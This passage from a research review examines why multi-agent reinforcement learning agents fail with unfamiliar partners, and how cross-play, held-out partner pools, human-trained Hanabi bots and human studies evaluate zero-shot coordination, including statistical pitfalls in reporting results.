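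This experiment has three limitations. It compares a partner that keeps pace with one that has stopped learning, and a partner that learns at half the speed might give different results. The level-4 agent never trains with the level-5 agent, so influence runs only one way, whereas in ordinary self-play both agents adapt and can develop a private convention together. These agents also used Q-learning with a replay buffer, which let them keep learning from some of their partner's earlier versions. PPO discards old episodes, so it might benefit less from those versions.

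Even so, agents that update at a shared pace can do well with partners they didn't train with, as the high-entropy PPO agents did in Hanabi.

### Whether narrow data cause the failures

The Hanabi experiment is evidence against the pace claim, but it supports the idea that narrow data are harmful. Cui and colleagues looked at cases where agents trained one level at a time lost all their lives with an unfamiliar partner. In more than 90% of these cases, the agents had predicted that the fatal move would earn points and the safe moves would lose them. Mistakes this basic suggest that the agents were in situations they had not encountered in training.

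Matiisen and colleagues also changed the data while all the agents continued to learn together. They tried three remedies in the landmark game:

- Shuffling the order of the agents at the start of each episode meant that an agent could no longer assume that the partner in a given position would go to a given landmark. Shuffled agents did about equally well with their training partners and with the Sheldon agents.
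- Sharing one network among all three agents made them better with the Sheldon agents but much worse with one another.
- Training several policies for each position, the remedy suggested by the inventors of MADDPG, improved scores with familiar partners but left the gap in place.

Shuffling largely removed the dependence on particular partners without changing the pace of learning. The number of partners can also be a misleading measure of variety, because the several policies for one position may all have learned to prefer the same landmark. However, the study covers only one small game, and shuffling changes both the situations each agent meets and what it can infer from its observations.

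Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, studied how quickly Hanabi agents adapt when they can practise with a new partner. Settings that affect the variety of the training data, such as the size of the replay buffer, made a significant difference, but so did settings of the learning process itself, such as the learning rate, so variety is not the only thing that matters. Even the best agents needed millions of steps of practice, so the results are weak evidence about how agents perform when they first meet a partner.

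### The study in which independent PPO did not fail

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, December 2025) reported that independent PPO agents had no trouble with a new teammate. In the game, two drones chase moving targets and two observers help the drones see them. Each of the four agents had its own network. In each test episode, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen agent with an agent trained earlier by a different algorithm, DDQN, which is a form of Q-learning.

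They compared independent PPO with two alternatives. One shared a network among agents with the same role. The other, rotation policy training, kept three policies for each agent, which learned by different algorithms, and picked one of them at random for every episode. The table shows average rewards, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Training method | Usual team | One agent replaced |
|---|---|---|
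| Independent PPO | 125 (142) | 129 (154) |
| Rotation policy training | 153 (157) | 175 (180) |
| PPO with shared networks | −4 (25) | 6 (36) |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that agents trained with independent PPO learned general ways to coordinate, even without varied teammates in training. They suggest that learning alongside changing teammates keeps agents from settling on a private convention. On this view, training together protects agents from the problem that *RPM* attributes to it.

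However, the test was fairly easy. Three of the four agents had trained together, so each of them still had two familiar teammates. All three averages went up when the stranger joined, which suggests it was at least as capable as the agent it replaced, or that the changes were noise. The game may also leave little room for conventions. When an observer comes near a target, nearby drones can see the target automatically, so they do not have to interpret a signal.

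The rewards also varied too much for a precise comparison. With standard deviations this large, even 400 episodes per condition would leave a standard error of about 10 points on the difference between 125 and 129, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between 129 and 175 does not show that varied teammates were useless.

A partner that keeps learning may offer more variety than one that has stopped, as in Hanabi, but the pair can still settle on a convention that no other agent shares. Benintendi and colleagues trained independent PPO agents with 48 seeds in the card-matching game described earlier. These agents also had teammates that kept learning, yet they solved the game with their own partners and did no better than chance with agents they had not trained with.

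The December study therefore adds to the evidence from Gathering and Pathfind that narrow training does not always lead to failure. But it does not show that narrow data are harmless in games where strangers may use different conventions.

### The missing comparison

No experiment described here changes the pace alone and then tests the agents with new partners. The test of ranked memory in *RPM* changed the partners' skill and behaviour as well as the pace. Rita and colleagues changed only the speed of learning, but they did not bring in new partners. Cui and colleagues did, but they compared learning partners with frozen ones.

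A suitable experiment could train pairs of agents with separate networks in a game such as Hanabi, where agents that did not train together are known to play badly together. In half the runs, both agents would update after every second batch of episodes. In the other half, they would take turns, with one agent updating after every batch for a long stretch while the other stayed fixed. Every agent would make the same total number of updates. All pairs would use their newest policies, play the same number of episodes and begin from the same distribution of start states. The researchers would then test all the agents with the same held-out partners.

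If the shared pace is to blame, the agents that took turns learning should lose less performance when paired with unfamiliar partners. The researchers would also need to record which situations and partner behaviours the agents met in training, because a change of pace might affect the results without making the training data more varied. Repeating the experiment with a centralised critic would show whether the training scheme makes a difference.

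The multi-timescale experiments already cover part of this design. They include runs in which only one agent learns at a time, in turns of up to 10,000 training steps, and use five seeds for each task. Pairing agents from different seeds would be an easy first test, although the researchers chose the learning rates separately for each method, and those rates could also affect the results.

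## What a test with unfamiliar partners can show

Pairing agents trained from different random seeds is the easiest way to test them with unfamiliar partners, but a good result may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar partner. For example, Off-Belief Learning trains agents to take a partner's actions literally. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) found that these agents averaged 24.2 points in Hanabi with agents from other runs, but only 5.2 with agents trained by other algorithms, the lowest of nine methods. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested nine entries with bots trained on human games, and Off-Belief Learning had the highest average, 21.04.

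Researchers who disagree about why agents fail with unfamiliar partners rely partly on different tests. Most of the evidence for added start states and high entropy comes from pairing agents trained with the same code but different random seeds. The evidence for partner pools includes games with people. In Hanabi, agents trained with high-entropy PPO did very well with agents from other seeds but badly with bots trained on human games, so each group of researchers can cite a test that its method passes.

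### Other seeds and other implementations

Hu and colleagues called cross-play between seeds a "cheap proxy" for playing with people. They reasoned that if agents from separate runs of one method fail together, they are unlikely to cope with partners trained another way, let alone with humans. A low score is therefore a warning, but a high score shows only that the agents learned compatible policies, perhaps because they share a habit.

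Agents that score poorly with partners from other runs of their own training method can still score better with partners trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen tested agents trained with SAD, a Q-learning method for Hanabi. These agents averaged 4.5 points with agents from other SAD runs but 7.3 with agents trained by other algorithms, which was higher than the score for Off-Belief Learning.

In the strict version of zero-shot coordination, each team writes its own code. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues published a test that comes closer to this, cross-implementation cross-play. For two implementations $k$ and $m$ with $S$ seeds each, the score is

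$$\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} XP(\pi_{k_i}, \pi_{m_j}),$$

where $XP$ is a pair's average return over both seatings. Their 176 Other-Play policies for Yokai came from the 22 variants mentioned in the first section. These implementations differed in details such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and the discount factor.

The 11 that played well enough to keep averaged 4.89 points between seeds of the same implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Testing with other seeds therefore seems a fair substitute for testing with other implementations for Other-Play in Yokai, though a real gap of about 0.3 points would still fit the data.

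The study covers one game, one method for coordinating with strangers and one underlying algorithm, independent PPO. All 22 implementations came from the same team, so they may share choices that other teams would make differently. Such choices can matter a lot, as they did when Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on itself.

### Other algorithms

Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs agents with partners that learned by a different method. Lucas and Allen define an algorithm's score as the average return of its agents when paired with agents from all the other algorithms in a pool. Their pool had 128 agents from nine algorithms, and each pair played 2,500 games.

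They also proposed a method of their own, Any-Play. One player receives a random number at the start of each episode, and the pair earns a bonus if the other player's network can infer that number. This encourages the first player to learn many recognisable styles and the second to adapt to them. Only the second player takes part in the tests. The last column of the table covers partners from three algorithms that were not designed for strangers:

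| Training method | Own partner | Other runs | Other algorithms | Algorithms not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same, with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Adding Other-Play raised the score with partners from other runs of the same algorithm by more than four points, but made no difference with partners trained by other algorithms. Across all nine methods, the correlation between these two scores was only 0.24. Lucas and Allen suggest that Off-Belief Learning does badly with other algorithms because its runs converge on a single policy, which agents trained in other ways need not learn.

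A good score here shows that an agent can handle several kinds of habit, but the score depends on which algorithms are in the pool, so scores from different pools are not comparable. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work, 74 used SAD and only five used Off-Belief Learning. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used a different pool that included several hand-written bots. In that pool, an Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 13.5, and Other-Play scored slightly higher than Any-Play (16.4 against 16.1).

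### Choosing held-out partners

Researchers can also build a pool of partners specifically for testing. Teiletche and colleagues, for example, scripted four partners for foraging, including one that heads for the nearest food and another that waits beside its food until its teammate arrives. For *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues collected 9 to 13 partners per task from three sources: independent PPO with varied seeds and rewards, a method that produces diverse partners, and hand-written programs. They then removed candidates that added no variety to the cross-play matrix.

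Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, turned the choice into a general procedure. They give each candidate partner the reward

$$r_w = r + \phi \cdot w,$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward, $\phi$ records events such as picking up a plate, and $w$ sets a bonus or penalty for each event. A second agent learns a best response to the candidate using only the game's reward. The procedure then selects partners whose best responses differ, because partners that look different may need exactly the same help.

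For each best response $i$, the list $\theta_i$ records how often each event occurs. The determinant of the matrix $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ measures how much the responses differ, and a larger determinant indicates a more varied set. With two kinds of event, responses with counts (3, 0) and (0, 3) give a determinant of 81. Counts of (3, 0) and (3, 1) give 9, and identical counts give 0. The final pool also includes earlier, weaker versions of the selected partners.

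*ZSC-Eval* divides an agent's score with each partner by the score of the best response to that partner, so that a good agent doesn't look bad just because its partner is unskilled. An agent that scores 100 where 200 is possible gets 0.5, and one that scores 36 where 40 is possible gets 0.9.

To check the procedure, the researchers ranked five training methods in two *Overcooked* kitchens by their scores with people. They then ranked the same methods using three kinds of artificial partner. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the human one, where 1 is perfect agreement:

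| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by *ZSC-Eval* | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A model that imitates human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

COLE, a method that keeps adding partners to its pool, ranked first in Counter Circuit when paired with self-play agents but fourth when paired with people. This is good evidence that the choice of test partners can change which method ranks first. It is weaker evidence for *ZSC-Eval*, because self-play came last in every ranking, which left only four methods to order.

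### Diverse partners or likely partners

Wang and colleagues argue that test partners must be diverse to cover the partners an agent will meet after training. Dizdarević and colleagues instead favour partners that matter in their own right, above all humans. The two aims can lead to opposite rankings. Suppose a pool has three partners, each following a different convention. Agent A scores 10 with each, while agent B scores 18, 5 and 4. Across the pool, A averages 10 and B averages 9. If 80% of real partners follow the first convention and 10% follow each of the others, B averages 15.3 and A still averages 10.

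Testing an agent with a diverse pool of partners shows how broadly it can coordinate, but predicting its average score in practice also requires knowing how common each kind of partner is. *ZSC-Eval* reduces this problem by letting developers train the test partners with rewards that suit the intended use. The paper acknowledges that someone still has to work out which events to reward, and that these rewards may not fully represent real partners.

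Later studies have adopted the procedure. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses it to select 12 test partners per kitchen from 60 candidates. *CooT* (2025) repeats its tests with two randomly drawn sets of partners to check how much the selection matters, and reports that the methods' relative performance stayed stable. This suggests the results did not depend on which partners were selected, but it cannot show whether the candidates resemble real partners.

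*CooT* also compares its training partners with its test partners. Their choices of action differed by 0.331 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, while a random policy differed from the test partners by 0.298. Comparison with a random policy is a weak check for overlap, because a random policy gives every action some probability and so never differs completely from any partner.

A stricter way to avoid overlap is to create the training and test partners by different methods. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents with partners that had learned by reinforcement learning and tested them with hand-written ones. The agents were sequence models meant to adapt from the history of play. They often scored below a random baseline and did not improve over repeated episodes. They also did badly in new kitchens,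 so unfamiliar partners may not be the main cause of the poor results.

### Bots trained on human games

For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built four Hanabi bots, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players draw on a shared collection of conventions.

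The researchers first trained networks to predict the human players' moves. These networks imitated people well but played badly in unfamiliar situations. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games.

The researchers then trained the networks further by self-play, minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{imitation}}, \pi_{\text{bot}}).$$

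The first term is the ordinary independent PPO loss, and the second penalises the bot for departing from the imitation network. The share of games that scored zero fell below 0.4%. The two-player bots still predicted 63% of human moves exactly, down from 66% and 71% before self-play, and gave hints about as often as people do.

Entrants cannot download the bots. They register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. They can train with 3,079 published human games. The main two-player results are:

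| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of the published games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| The bots' own training method, using only the published games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| Imitation of the published games alone | 2.12 | 0 |

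Off-Belief Learning used no human games. People's hints may often mean roughly what they literally reveal, which would suit this method better than the private signals of other trained agents do. The fictitious co-play result comes from a single training run. DeepSeek-R1 is now an old language model and was tested in only 100 games. The coding agents described earlier did much better with bots of this kind.

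A good score shows that an agent can play with something close to an experienced hanab.live player. It gives little evidence of how well the agent would play with beginners or groups that use other conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues also note that the bots still need to be tested in games with people.

### People

Testing agents with people avoids the question of whether a bot partner is realistic, but researchers still have to decide what counts as success. Siu and colleagues had 241 people play Hanabi with AI partners and rate them. The team's score only weakly predicted which partners people preferred, and self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. The variety of an agent's actions, how often it made obviously good or bad moves, and its scores with other algorithms were better predictors than the team's score. These correlations are based on only eight agents,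 one of which played at random.

In the *Overcooked* experiments for *ZSC-Eval*, by contrast, people's rankings of their partners generally agreed with the scores. How well scores match people's preferences may therefore depend on the game, and the highest-scoring method will not always be the one people want to play with.

Simmons and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with people. They plan to have each of their 100 participants play alone and with all four types of agent. Differences in human skill can also distort a comparison, so they will compare the agents relative to each person's own baseline to keep an agent from gaining by being paired with better players.

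### Averages that hide failures

Suppose two agents each play with the same five partners:

| Agent | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Partner 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 15 |

The means are equal, although agent B fails completely with one partner in five. The median even favours B. Reporting the lowest score, or the share of games that score zero, would reveal these failures.

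Similarly, in the human-like Hanabi test, fictitious co-play and Other-Play have almost the same mean score, but fictitious co-play's median is 16 and Other-Play's is 19. If Other-Play's successful games averaged about 19 points, it must have scored zero in roughly a quarter of all games. A person might reasonably prefer a partner that usually scores less but rarely scores zero.

*ZSC-Eval* summarises its results with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. This makes the summary less sensitive to outliers. But with 12 partners and one score for each, the mean leaves out the three lowest scores, so an agent could fail completely with three partners without any effect on its result.

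### Pairings that share an agent

Ten training runs give a cross-play matrix with 90 cells off the diagonal. Each run appears in 18 of these cells, so one unusual run affects many of them at once, and the 90 results are not independent.

For example, suppose each run has an equal chance of producing a good or a bad agent, and each good agent adds 10 points to a pair's score. The average over the 90 cells is then twice the average contribution of ten agents, and its true standard error is about 3.2 points. The usual formula for 90 independent scores gives only about 0.7 points. Using that figure, a two-point difference between methods would look convincing even though it could easily be due to chance.

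The expanded version of the high-entropy study described earlier, first published as *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (Forkel and Foerster, 2025), sets out a correct method. To get $m$ independent scores in a game with $n$ players, researchers train $m \times n$ runs and use each run in only one team. In a two-player game, ten runs give five independent pairs, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by $\sqrt{5}$.

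Wolski and colleagues used this approach within each implementation. In one implementation, three of the eight runs were noticeably weak, and they warn that a full matrix would give those runs a disproportionate number of pairings. However, a full matrix includes every run equally often, so its average is unbiased. Treating the cells as independent would make the standard error wrong.

The expanded study itself used the ordinary standard error formula for its main Hanabi results, partly because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours. The formula gave a standard error of 1.89 for the two-player cross-play score at the lower entropy coefficient. But the other set of runs mentioned earlier, with apparently the same settings, scored almost four standard errors higher.

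Playing more games measures each pair's score more precisely, but it cannot show how much the results would change if the researchers trained new agents. Lucas and Allen report standard errors of 0.02 or less, which they credit to the almost 41 million games their agents played, but their pool contained only five agents trained with Off-Belief Learning.

The choice of test partners also adds uncertainty. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues treat each test partner as a separate task and calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the training runs within it. These intervals account for chance differences between training runs, but apply only to the 9 to 13 partners in the test. Estimating how an agent would do with other partners of the same kinds would require resampling the partners as well.
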